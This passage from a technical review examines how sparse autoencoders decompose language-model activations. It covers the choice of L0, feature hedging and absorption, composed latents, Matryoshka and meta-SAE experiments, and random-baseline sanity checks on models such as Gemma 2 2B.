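A better search for codes can also lower error. In their larger *SynthSAEBench* test, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to fit what is still unexplained, reconstructed best but recovered features poorly. The best features came from Matryoshka SAEs, which reconstructed poorly and also train smaller nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own.

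When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, making them overlap more, matching pursuit explained more of the variation in the activations, but its features got worse. The other types explained less of the variation. This is probably because a stronger search can exploit accidental overlaps between directions. Bricken and colleagues had a related worry when they chose a simple encoder.

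### Too high is less harmful than too low

When L0 is above the true L0, the correct dictionary reconstructs the activations, so no wrong dictionary can do much better. The spare latents allow other exact solutions, though, and the limit on L0 no longer helps to choose among them. When L0 is below the true L0, a wrong dictionary has lower reconstruction error than the correct one. This fits the results for the SAEs with an L0 of 18, which kept many correct latents, and those with an L0 of 5, which kept none.

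Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed L0 during training. They started one SAE at an L0 of 20 and another at 2, moved both gradually to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps, then trained them for another 5,000 steps. The first learned the correct features, but the second still had many wrong ones. By then the correct dictionary would have had a lower error, so the second SAE appears to have been stuck in a local minimum. More than 5,000 steps at the right L0 might have fixed this, but anyone unsure of the right value should start high.

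JumpReLU SAEs give some reason to think that ordinary practice isn't always so fragile. The person training one sets the penalty λ rather than L0 itself. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used Anthropic's version of the training method on the 50-feature model, L0 stayed near 11 over a wide range of λ. This makes sense if features are clearly present or absent. Dropping a present feature raises the error a lot, while an extra latent lowers it very little, so many values of λ fall between the two. In a language model, where a feature may be present only faintly, the gap could be much smaller. On Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the same researchers varied λ and got JumpReLU SAEs with widely different L0 values. At low L0, these had the same problems as BatchTopK SAEs.

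### A warning sign in the dictionary

Without the true features, a researcher needs some other sign that latents are mixtures. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of dictionary directions:

c_dec = 2/(h(h − 1)) · Σ |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|

Here h is the number of latents, and the sum runs over every pair once. If many latents take on a share of the same common feature, their directions become more alike and c_dec rises. For perpendicular features, two latents with shares γᵢ and γⱼ of the same extra feature have a cosine similarity of γᵢγⱼ, so shares of 0.3 give a similarity of 0.09. In the 50-feature model, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11, and it was still lowest at roughly 11 when the researchers squeezed the 50 features into 40 dimensions.

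The measure c_dec can only detect mixing that affects much of the dictionary. Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B already have an average absolute similarity of about 0.017. If 1% of 32,768 latents each had a 0.3 share of the same feature, c_dec would rise by less than 0.00001. There is also no proof that c_dec is lowest at the true L0. The accompanying theorem shows that c_dec rises when a shared feature is mixed into perpendicular directions, but a real model's features may have similar directions because their meanings are related.

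### L0 and probing in language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso checked c_dec against sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a labelled concept. They used the benchmark from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which has 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, a probe uses the k latents whose average values differ most between the yes and no examples, and learns how to weight them. Kantamneni and colleagues had already found on Gemma 2 9B that SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes, while the number of latents made relatively little difference.

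Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents at many values of L0, on one layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. For Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum, as in the toy models. For Gemma, it was almost flat over a wide range of L0 and rose steeply only at low L0. In both models, the steep rise began as L0 fell below about 200, and probing scores were best near that value. On a later layer of Gemma, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. Most of the published SAEs they looked up had an L0 below 100, which is too low by this standard.

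If the probing results are right about an L0 of 200, existing theorems may not guarantee that codes at that level are unique. At this size, the worst-case guarantee discussed earlier covers at most 25 active latents, and the average-case results don't specify how far they extend.

The exact figure is open to doubt because c_dec barely changes with L0 in Gemma's long flat region, and its lowest point lies somewhere in that region instead of at the bend. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore recommend c_dec mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly wrong, especially low ones. They also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training to minimize c_dec. This worked well in toy models, but on language models it needed a lot of tuning, partly because c_dec responds slowly to changes in L0.

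Probing is also biased, because the probe can learn its own threshold, so a latent that fires too often lowers the score only slightly. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) compared probing scores with the truth for 35 SAEs trained on synthetic activations. The scores tracked how well the latents' directions matched the true features more closely than they tracked how accurately the latents fired. In most types of SAE, firing accuracy peaked at some L0 and declined above it, while the match in direction stayed high. Similarly, in *SynthSAEBench*, latents at a higher L0 missed fewer occurrences of their features but fired more often when the features were absent. So even if probing scores peak at an L0 of 200, a lower L0 may be better for someone who wants each latent to fire only when its feature is present.

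Chanin also shuffled the dictionary of a published Gemma SAE, so that each latent had another latent's direction. Its average probe accuracy stayed at 0.881, because probing uses only the encoder. Shuffling doesn't change c_dec either, because the dictionary still contains the same pairs of directions. An SAE could therefore score well on both measures while reconstructing activations from the wrong directions. Its reconstruction error would be high, however, so that error is still a useful check even though it is a poor way to rank dictionaries.

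### Dictionaries with too few latents

An SAE can also fail to represent all the features because it has too few latents in total. A latent then takes on parts of correlated features that have no latent of their own. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) is named after this effect and demonstrates it with a single latent and two perpendicular features, where f₁ is present in 25% of samples.

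| How often f₂ is present | What the latent learned |
|---|---|
| 20% of samples, regardless of f₁ | f₁ alone |
| 20% of samples with f₁, never without it | f₁ plus about a quarter as much f₂ |
| 20% of samples with f₁, 10% of those without | f₁ plus some f₂ under a weak L1 penalty, f₁ alone under a strong one |
| 10% of samples with f₁, 20% of those without | f₁ minus some f₂ |

In the first row, the decoder's offset included f₂ at a strength of 0.2, equal to f₂'s frequency. This supports the explanation above for why uncorrelated features don't mix.

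The quarter in the second row is close to the amount of f₂ that minimizes the error alone. In this row, f₁ fires alone in 20% of samples and with f₂ in another 5%. A latent that points exactly along f₁, with no offset, has an average error of 0.05. Adding 0.24 times as much f₂ reduces this to 0.038, the lowest value one direction can reach. The L1 penalty can't prevent this mixing, because f₂ never appears without f₁, so mixing it in doesn't make the latent fire more often. In the third row, f₂ sometimes appears alone, so a mixed latent fires more often and a strong enough penalty removes the mixture. With two latents, the SAE learned both features correctly in the last two cases despite the correlation.

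In language models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso looked for the effect by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE. They trained it for another 250 million tokens, along with an unmodified copy. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, its direction should change along the directions of the new latents. They measured this change and subtracted the change expected along random directions.

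On Gemma 2 2B, the result was much larger for dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest size tested. In a separate test with one added latent, the new latent responded to stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most to it responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link to stylesheets.

L0 had only a minor effect on this measure. This is compatible with *Sparse but Wrong*, because the test detects only what moves from old latents to new ones. If a low L0 has mixed two features that already have latents, adding more latents won't necessarily separate them.

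Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but worsens absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one has taken over its direction. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but their inner parts are narrow dictionaries, which increases hedging. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two by changing the weight of the inner parts in the loss. In a toy model with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 made the two distortions nearly cancel. On Gemma, they gave each part about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, and probing improved compared with both ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs. They doubt that a single weight can be right for every feature.

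### Whether a language model has a true L0

Even in a toy model, where the experimenter sets the true L0, the best L0 for an SAE depends on the size of its dictionary. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for the 50 features, its latents were cleanest near an L0 of 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present at once. The latents were still imperfect because of hedging. A language model probably has more features than any SAE has latents, so a best L0 of 200 for an SAE with 32,768 latents would depend on the dictionary size as well as on Gemma. A larger dictionary should need a higher L0.

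One average L0 may not suit every latent either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how strongly Gemma's activations project onto the dictionary directions of BatchTopK SAEs. At very low and very high L0, the projections spread widely around zero, as they would if latents were mixtures of features. At an L0 of 750, most projections were closer to zero than at 200, but a second group had appeared at large values. The researchers suspect that some latents were now firing too often while others had become cleaner. BatchTopK can't correct both at once because it uses one threshold for all latents after training. JumpReLU can adjust them separately, which may be why it did much better on probes at high L0.

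Counting the features present also requires a threshold for how strong a feature must be to count as present, and a language model may have no natural threshold. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made feature strengths vary more in *SynthSAEBench*, weak features became hard to distinguish from the interference caused by overlapping directions, and latents fired less accurately in every type of SAE.

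The count also depends on the choice of features. The elephant in the earlier example can be counted as one animal or as fifty attributes. The activation is the same either way, so measuring it alone can't determine whether the true L0 is 1 or 50. Some researchers instead choose L0 by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an explanation, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that this works only for comparing SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error.

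## Why the sparsest dictionary can merge or hide concepts

An SAE can also distort features even with no reconstruction error. It may learn a composed latent, such as "sidewalktree", that represents a combination of features, or a specific latent may absorb a general one. Both lower L0 without adding reconstruction error, so training for low L0 favors them over the correct dictionary.

### What a combined latent saves

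Suppose feature A is present in 30% of inputs, feature B in 20%, and both together in 10%. With one latent for each feature, L0 is 0.5. If a third latent fires in place of the other two whenever both features are present, A's latent fires on 20% of inputs, B's on 10% and the combined one on 10%, so L0 falls to 0.4. In general, the extra latent lowers L0 from pA + pB to pA + pB − pAB. The reconstruction is just as good if A and B always have the same relative strength when they occur together.

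An ordinary encoder can manage this in one step. If a and b are the strengths of two perpendicular features, each either 0 or 1, the three latents are

ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), ReLU(a + b − 1)

and exactly one of them is active whenever either feature is present. The L1 penalty has the same preference. Two separate latents at strength 1 cost 2, while a single latent pointing along the diagonal costs √2, or about 1.41.

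The combined latent takes up a place in the dictionary that could have gone to another feature. Training may make this exchange, according to an argument from early 2024. For example, an SAE might have three latents, no offset and a penalty of λ for each active latent, with inputs built from three perpendicular features of strength 1. The first two features are common and often occur together, while the third is rare. Using the third latent for the combination, which is not itself a feature, leaves the rare feature without a latent. This increases the average error by p₃, the fraction of inputs with the rare feature, but reduces the average penalty by λ(p₁₂ + p₃), where p₁₂ is the fraction with both common features. With λ = 0.1 and p₁₂ = 20%, the combination gives a lower total loss if the rare feature is present in fewer than about 2.2% of inputs.

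Adding latents doesn't necessarily separate the two common features. If they occur together in varying proportions, the SAE can use the extra latents for more mixtures of the same pair. Lowering λ weakens the incentive to merge features but makes the code less sparse, and there is no guarantee that an intermediate value avoids both problems.

### Coloured shapes

Suppose a model represents a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle, each as the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. A dictionary with latents for "blue", "red", "square" and "circle" needs two active latents to represent each object. A dictionary with a separate latent for each of the four objects needs only one. Both dictionaries have four latents and reconstruct every object exactly, so minimizing L0 selects the object dictionary, even though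 the later layers use colour and shape. Minimizing the number of bits needed to specify the active latents can instead produce a tie, because specifying one of four objects takes two bits, and so does specifying one of two colours and one of two shapes.

With more colours and shapes, the composed dictionary is still sparser but needs more latents:

| Objects | Latents for colours and shapes (L0 = 2) | Latents for whole objects (L0 = 1) |
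|---|---|---|
| 2 colours, 2 shapes | 4 | 4 |
| 3 colours, 3 shapes | 6 | 9 |
| 20 colours, 50 shapes | 70 | 1,000 |

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, use an example with three colours and three shapes to explain why larger SAEs should more often combine features into single latents. A small dictionary doesn't have enough latents for every colour-shape combination, so it represents colours and shapes separately.

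In toy experiments in 2024, researchers trained a small network to store four features, x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂, in two dimensions. Every input contained one x and one y. The network put x₁ and x₂ in opposite directions along one axis, and y₁ and y₂ in opposite directions along a perpendicular axis. Over a wide range of learning rates and L1 penalties, SAEs trained on these activations mostly learned composed latents, which lay along the diagonals and each combined one x with one y.

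In the first version, the x and the y in each input had the same strength, so every activation lay on a diagonal. Critics pointed out that the SAEs had therefore found the right directions for that data, and one of the experimenters agreed. In the second version, the two strengths varied independently, and the SAEs learned the diagonals even more cleanly. A few runs with a high learning rate and a weak penalty found the separate features, but other runs reached a lower loss with composed features.

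L0 doesn't explain this second result. With independent strengths between 0 and 1, the activations fill a square, and almost every point in it needs two active latents whichever dictionary the SAE uses. The L1 penalty is lower for the diagonals, averaging about 0.94 compared with 1 for the separate features. Penalizing the number of active latents directly would not have favored the diagonals, so the experiment is better evidence against L1 than against sparsity in general.

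### When separate latents are sparser

Composed latents aren't always sparser than separate ones. Suppose each input contains several features from each of two groups, and a composed latent fires whenever both of its parts are present. With two features from each group, the composed and separate dictionaries both have an L0 of 4. With three from each group, the separate dictionary is sparser, with an L0 of 6 rather than 9, because the six features form nine pairs.

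The figure of 9 holds only if every applicable pair fires. If all six features have the same strength, three composed latents are enough, since each can cover two features. But there are six ways to pair the features, and a one-step encoder scores each latent separately, so all nine get the same score. A stronger search could choose just three, but the choice would be arbitrary, and a "blue square" latent would then fire on only some blue squares.

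Sparsity favours separate features in some cases and combinations in others, depending on how many features occur together and how large the dictionary is. Knowing these does not tell a researcher which the later layers read. A model might read colour and shape separately even when latents for whole objects give a lower L0, or it might have a circuit for each combination even when separate latents give a lower L0. A researcher could build an SAE that favours separate colour and shape latents, but would first need to know that the model reads colour and shape separately.

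Some researchers consider "red square" a minor error because it is a readable concept, and someone who finds it learns that the model represents both redness and squareness. That person can also still find the influence of "red" on later layers in whatever "red square" and "red circle" have in common. On this view, the serious failure would be a dictionary that people can't read at all.

Critics answer that the same defence would cover the model's own neurons. The neurons hold the whole activation without error, and anyone who studied the later layers closely enough could work out the features from them. A decomposition was supposed to find the units that make those layers simple. The defenders are right that neurons are often much harder to read, so a composed latent can still be a useful explanation for people. But it makes the computation look complicated, as the earlier dictionary of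 a thousand animals did with the size circuit. It also gives no way to represent a red octagon if the SAE never saw one in training.

### How a specific latent absorbs a general one

Absorption is the special case in which one feature never occurs without the other. If A is "animal" and B is "elephant", then pAB equals pB because every elephant is an animal, and the formula pA + pB − pAB reduces to pA. A latent for "elephant but not animal" would never fire, so the SAE can leave it out. The SAE can therefore reduce the number of active latents without adding a latent to the dictionary, so limiting the dictionary's size does not prevent absorption.

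Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect absorption in *A is for Absorption* and proved that it lowers the usual loss. Let f₁ be the "animal" direction and f₂ a perpendicular "elephant" direction, both with strength 1 when present. The proof uses a family of SAEs with a parameter δ between 0 and 1. The animal latent measures the activation along f₁ − δf₂ and writes f₁, while the elephant latent measures it along f₂ and writes f₂ + δf₁.

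| Input | Animal latent | Elephant latent | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animal other than an elephant | 1 | 0 | f₁ |
| An elephant | 1 − δ | 1 | f₁ + f₂ |

The reconstruction is exact for every δ. For an elephant, the two latents sum to 2 − δ, so the L1 penalty falls steadily as δ rises from 0 to 1. The correct solution is δ = 0, but at δ = 1 the animal latent no longer activates on elephants. If animals appear in 25% of inputs and elephants in 5%, this lowers L0 from 0.30 to 0.25.

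The proof lets the directions have any length, but the effect remains when their lengths are fixed at one, as they usually are. The elephant latent then has to rise to 1.41 at full absorption, but the total activation for an elephant still falls from 2 to 1.41. L0 changes only when the animal latent reaches zero, so the L1 penalty gives training a gradient toward absorption that L0 does not provide.

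To test the prediction, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features. One feature was present in 25% of samples and each of the others in 5%. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rarer features could appear only with the common one, its latent took on the common feature's direction, and the common feature's own latent stopped firing on samples containing both. The other two features were unaffected.

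The effect was weaker in less tidy data, where a latent could fire below its feature's true strength instead of not firing at all. When the parent's strength varied, its latent sometimes fired alongside the child's, at 0.22 where the true strength was 1, and sometimes didn't fire. When the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent still fired at 0.67 instead of 1 if both were present.

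BatchTopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but Chanin and colleagues found absorption there too, in a toy model with 12 features and an L0 limit of 2. The feature frequencies they used give a true L0 of 2.14, so the correct dictionary slightly exceeds the limit, while the absorbing one needs only 1.9. With a limit above 2.14, both dictionaries would have zero error, and the loss wouldn't favor absorption. This is another reason to err on the high side with L0, at least for SAEs with a fixed limit.

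### First letters in Gemma

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in the language model Gemma 2 2B using the first letter of a word, a general feature with known correct answers. Their prompts gave the model a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then asked about a new word. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activation at that word to establish what information it contained. They then looked for the latent closest to each letter's probe in every SAE for this model with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's published collection of SAEs.

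No SAE had letter latents that matched the probes. In one layer 3 SAE with an L0 of 59, a latent seemed to represent "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines the share of a latent's firings that are correct with the share of true cases it catches, and a perfect score is 1. This latent fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", even though the model could identify the word's first letter.

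A latent that fired on variants of the word "short" had taken the place of the main "starts with S" latent. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Switching it off damaged the model's answer far more than switching off any other latent. When the researchers removed the probe's direction from it before switching it off, there was almost no effect.

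Besides exposing a gap in the latent's label, this last step gives evidence from the model's behavior, independent of any preference for tidy concepts, that "starts with S" is a separate feature that the SAE merged into the latent. If the model had stored "short" as an indivisible unit, removing one small component of the latent should not have changed the answer so much. The answer depended on the same direction that the probe had found across words starting with S.

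To count cases of absorption, Chanin and colleagues took the words whose letter the probe identified but for which none of that letter's main latents activated. They recorded absorption only if one other latent pointed at least slightly along the probe's direction and had by far the largest effect on the answer. The rule misses partial absorption and absorption spread across several latents, so it probably undercounts. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma's 26 layers, because by then the model has moved the letter information to a later position in the prompt.

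Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The researchers also found it in both L1 and TopK SAEs that they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. At low L0, the letter latents missed many words but were usually right when they fired. Raising L0 helped them catch more words but also made them fire wrongly more often. Average F1 was best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, well below the 200 at which the probing tests described earlier did best. The best value also varied by letter, and for rare letters such as Z it was the lowest L0 available.

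### Splitting compared with absorption

A general latent can also split into specific ones that leave no odd exceptions, which researchers call feature splitting. In a layer 0 SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. A classifier using both had an F1 about 0.08 higher than one using a single latent, and each further latent added less than 0.01. Chanin and colleagues don't consider this kind of splitting a problem in itself, since both latents mean what they appear to mean and the pair is easy to find.

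Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) are more critical of splitting in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. If a "punctuation mark" latent splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, the dictionary no longer has a separate latent for the general concept, which the model may well use. Each specific latent includes a copy of the concept instead. Whether that is an error depends on what the later layers use, as with the coloured shapes. Absorption is harder to justify because it leaves a general latent that is misleading. The examples on which a "starts with S" latent fires most strongly will look correct, but a monitor that relies on the latent will miss cases without warning.

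### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Absorption in an L1 SAE depends on a mismatch between the encoder and decoder. The animal latent's decoder direction is f₁, but its encoder direction is f₁ − f₂, so it doesn't activate on elephants. Using the same weights for the encoder and decoder prevents this mismatch. In the four-feature toy model, SAEs with tied weights recovered every feature. They also recovered all ten features in a nine-dimensional space, where the directions had to overlap, although the reconstruction was no longer exact.

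Tied weights stop the encoder from causing absorption, but other parts of the SAE can still switch off the parent latent. A TopK limit does this when it is too low. The earlier SAE that could use only one latent at a time had tied weights, but its best dictionary still contained the scaled sum f₁ + f₂. When both features are present, the latent for this sum scores higher than the latent for f₁, so the limit switches the f₁ latent off.

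Another proposal is to penalize latents for having similar directions, since "blue square" and "blue circle" overlap, while "blue" and "square" don't have to. In a quick trial on a one-layer language model with 8,192 latents, the penalty lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, from 0.846 at an L0 of about 17 to 0.828 at an L0 of about 18. The trial didn't measure whether the latents became more correct.

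### Matryoshka dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs change the loss instead. Bussmann and colleagues choose sizes m₁ < m₂ < … for the nested dictionaries and add up the errors from reconstructing with only the first m₁ latents, the first m₂ latents, and so on up to the full dictionary.

The animal example shows why this helps. Suppose the inner dictionary contains only the animal latent and the full dictionary contains both latents. If the animal latent doesn't fire on an elephant, the inner reconstruction is empty and its error is 2. If it fires, it supplies f₁ and the error is 1. The full dictionary reconstructs the elephant exactly in both cases. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the error for every elephant, while avoiding it adds only one active latent. But an inner dictionary this small has the hedging problem described earlier.

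On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents and four inner dictionaries, the smallest with 2,048. They compared them with several other types of SAE, using the first-letter test among others. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average number of latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
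| Variation in the activations explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer, and the slightly worse reconstruction would lower the Matryoshka SAE's rank on the usual plot.

For a small model trained on children's stories, a 300-latent SAE had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a 1,000-latent SAE, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A 25,000-latent Matryoshka SAE had specific latents for "Lily" and "Sue", and also a general latent for female words that still fired on both names.

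The rest of the evidence is more mixed. Bussmann and colleagues reported large gains on two further benchmarks. Spurious correlation removal tests whether switching off a few latents can remove a bias from a classifier, such as associating nurses with women. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether switching off the latents for one class leaves classifiers for other classes unaffected. Chanin's 2026 audit found that scores on both can fall as an SAE trains, and that rerunning the second test on the same SAE with a different random seed could change its score by over 20%. He recommends against using either, so these gains are weak evidence. The audit didn't cover the absorption measure, but it found that most benchmarks couldn't reliably distinguish Matryoshka SAEs with one, two, three or four levels, which leaves little basis for fine-tuning the design.

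Models trained on chess and Othello provide a different check, because the state of the board supplies a list of plausible features. On these models, Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as other types at an L0 up to 150 and somewhat worse above it. A possible reason is that the squares of a board don't form a hierarchy, so there was little absorption to prevent. The method also prevents absorption only across the boundaries between nested dictionaries. If "animal" and "elephant" are both in the innermost one, the loss doesn't discourage absorption between them. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nothing guarantees that the same useful latents reappear in another training run or at another L0.

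Bussmann and colleagues conclude that absorption and related problems come from shortsighted training objectives rather than fundamental limits of SAEs. Their results support this for absorption. But they reduced absorption by also requiring general latents to be useful by themselves, and reconstruction was slightly worse at the same L0. The results are therefore evidence for changing the objective rather than for minimizing active latents more effectively.

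### Breaking latents into smaller ones

If larger SAEs compose features, we should be able to take their latents apart. Leask and colleagues tried this as part of a test of whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They used eight SAEs of different sizes, all trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, and two Gemma Scope SAEs.

Some latents from a larger SAE reduced the error when added to a smaller one, so the smaller SAE had been missing something. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE tested, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". Other latents increased the error when added, because the smaller SAE already contained the same information. Swapping these in for their counterparts usually lowered L0. Some resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at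 once, as a latent that combines them would.

Leask and colleagues broke latents down by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 dictionary directions of a larger GPT-2 SAE instead of on activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four for each direction. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It split the latent for the Android operating system into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

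The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variation in the directions. Four directions chosen from 2,304 random ones would capture only about 5% of a random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so the latents share a lot of structure. To check that the meta-latents made sense, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent's description from five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size, which suggests that large dictionaries partly consist of combinations of what small ones contain.

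Bussmann and colleagues later applied the same test to Matryoshka SAEs. For dictionaries of 36,864 latents, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variation in the Matryoshka directions, compared with 55% for BatchTopK. Nested training seems to reduce composition, but much less than it reduces first-letter absorption.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a single correct set of units, because small SAEs leave features out and large ones merge them. They recommend choosing the size to suit the task and aren't sure that canonical units exist. They give strong evidence against the older hope that a large enough SAE would converge on the true features, although they studied only two models and no very large SAEs.

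The breakdown into meta-latents is weaker evidence that the meta-latents are any closer to the truth. A meta-SAE also minimizes active latents, so it can merge and hide concepts for the same reasons. An approximate breakdown also doesn't prove that the original latent was wrong. Even ideal features might share some structure that a smaller dictionary could summarize, just as the elephant in the earlier example can be both a sum of attributes and a unit that circuits read directly. "Starts with a capital E" is probably a feature that the Einstein latent absorbed. "Scientist" may be another, or the model may represent Einstein as an individual whose direction happens to be near those of other scientists. The dictionary directions are the same in both cases, so we could only tell which is right from how the model uses them.

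## Tests of sparse dictionaries on trained language models

On trained language models, researchers test a dictionary for properties they expect true features to have. They check whether a short description predicts when a latent fires, whether one latent can detect a concept, whether changing a latent changes the output as expected, and whether a second training run finds the same latents. A wrong dictionary can pass each test, so a good score means little until researchers know how well such a dictionary would do.

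### Scoring one latent at a time

An automated interpretability score measures how well a written description predicts a latent's behaviour. A language model writes the description after reading passages that activated the latent. A model then uses the description to guess which new passages activate the latent, and the score is the share of correct guesses.

The meaning of the score depends on how the new passages are chosen. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 50 passages that activated the latent and 50 that didn't, so random guessing scores 0.5. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used 14 passages, ten of them drawn at random from the text. If a latent is so rare that none of those ten activates it, a judge that always answers "no" scores 10/14, or 0.71.

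Neither version uses the latent's direction in the dictionary. A latent that fires only on French poetry could get a perfect score even if its direction had a negative "Harry Potter" component, as in the earlier example.

A high average score also doesn't mean that the dictionary as a whole explains an activation. One fully trained SAE in the study by Korznikov and colleagues had 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active per token, and an average score of 0.90. Suppose that on a single token its descriptions also gave the wrong prediction for 10% of the active latents and 10% of the inactive ones. Someone with only the descriptions would correctly expect 144 of the 160 active latents to be active, but would also expect this of about 7,360 inactive ones. Only about one in 52 of the latents they expected to be active would be.

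One test of the whole set of latents is how well the model still predicts text from reconstructed activations. Wang and colleagues found that their SAEs did well on this test at every L0 and slightly better at high L0. But the test doesn't measure whether people can understand the latents.

### Whether lower L0 gives more interpretable latents

Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B. They used five types of SAE and six L0 values from about 50 to 820. Average interpretability scores gradually fell as L0 rose.

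This is the most direct evidence that lower L0 helps, but the test may cause part of the decline. At an L0 of 50, the average latent fires on 0.3% of tokens, so it would fire at least once in about 6% of random 21-token passages if its firings were independent. At an L0 of 820, it would fire in about 66% of them. The true figures are probably lower, because firings cluster and the test ignores very weak ones. Still, the judge gets mostly easy negatives at low L0 and many more weak positives at high L0.

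Extremely low L0 doesn't seem to improve interpretability further. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia-1B with small dictionaries and only four active latents. These SAEs scored about as well on interpretability as much larger SAEs with 32 active latents, but reconstructed the activations much less accurately.

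Some pressure toward sparsity matters. In an informal experiment on a model trained on the board game Othello, an SAE without a sparsity penalty had only one latent that reliably detected the state of a square, while an SAE with an L1 penalty had 29. An SAE with a different penalty had 38, even though about a third of its latents were clearly active on an average input. The best result therefore didn't require an especially low L0.

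Within the usual range, lower L0 probably makes individual latents easier to describe, but not necessarily more accurate. Probing scores in Gemma 2 2B were best near an L0 of 200. In toy models, setting L0 too low mixed features together in the dictionary directions, which interpretability scores don't measure.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested what a poor dictionary would score by training SAEs with parts held at or near random values. One had fixed random decoder directions and a trained encoder. In another, training could change the decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A third had fixed random encoder directions, but its thresholds and decoder were trained.

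They compared these with fully trained SAEs on probing and editing. The probing test is like the one described earlier, with one or five latents for each concept. The editing test copies selected latents from one word to another. For example, copying from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan, but still treat French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at preserving the others. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

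| SAE | Variation explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The SAE with a decoder kept near random scored 0.88 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

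Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. The closest matches come mostly from the baseline whose decoder is kept near random. Its limit, a cosine similarity of 0.8, allows a direction to have a random component of 0.8 and a learned component of 0.6. Because random directions in this space are nearly perpendicular, a learned component of 0.6 can tie a latent closely to a feature. Tightening the limit to 0.95, which leaves a learned component of at most 0.31, lowered the editing score only to 0.68 and the one-latent probing score to 0.64. The extra freedom to learn under the looser limit therefore explains only some of the result.

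Probing and interpretability scores don't depend on the dictionary directions, as Chanin showed for probing by testing a shuffled dictionary. Both SAEs with restricted decoders had freely trained encoders, so their good scores aren't evidence that random latents are interpretable. The random encoder is a better test of random latents, and it did clearly worse on interpretability. Its probing score of 0.64 is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

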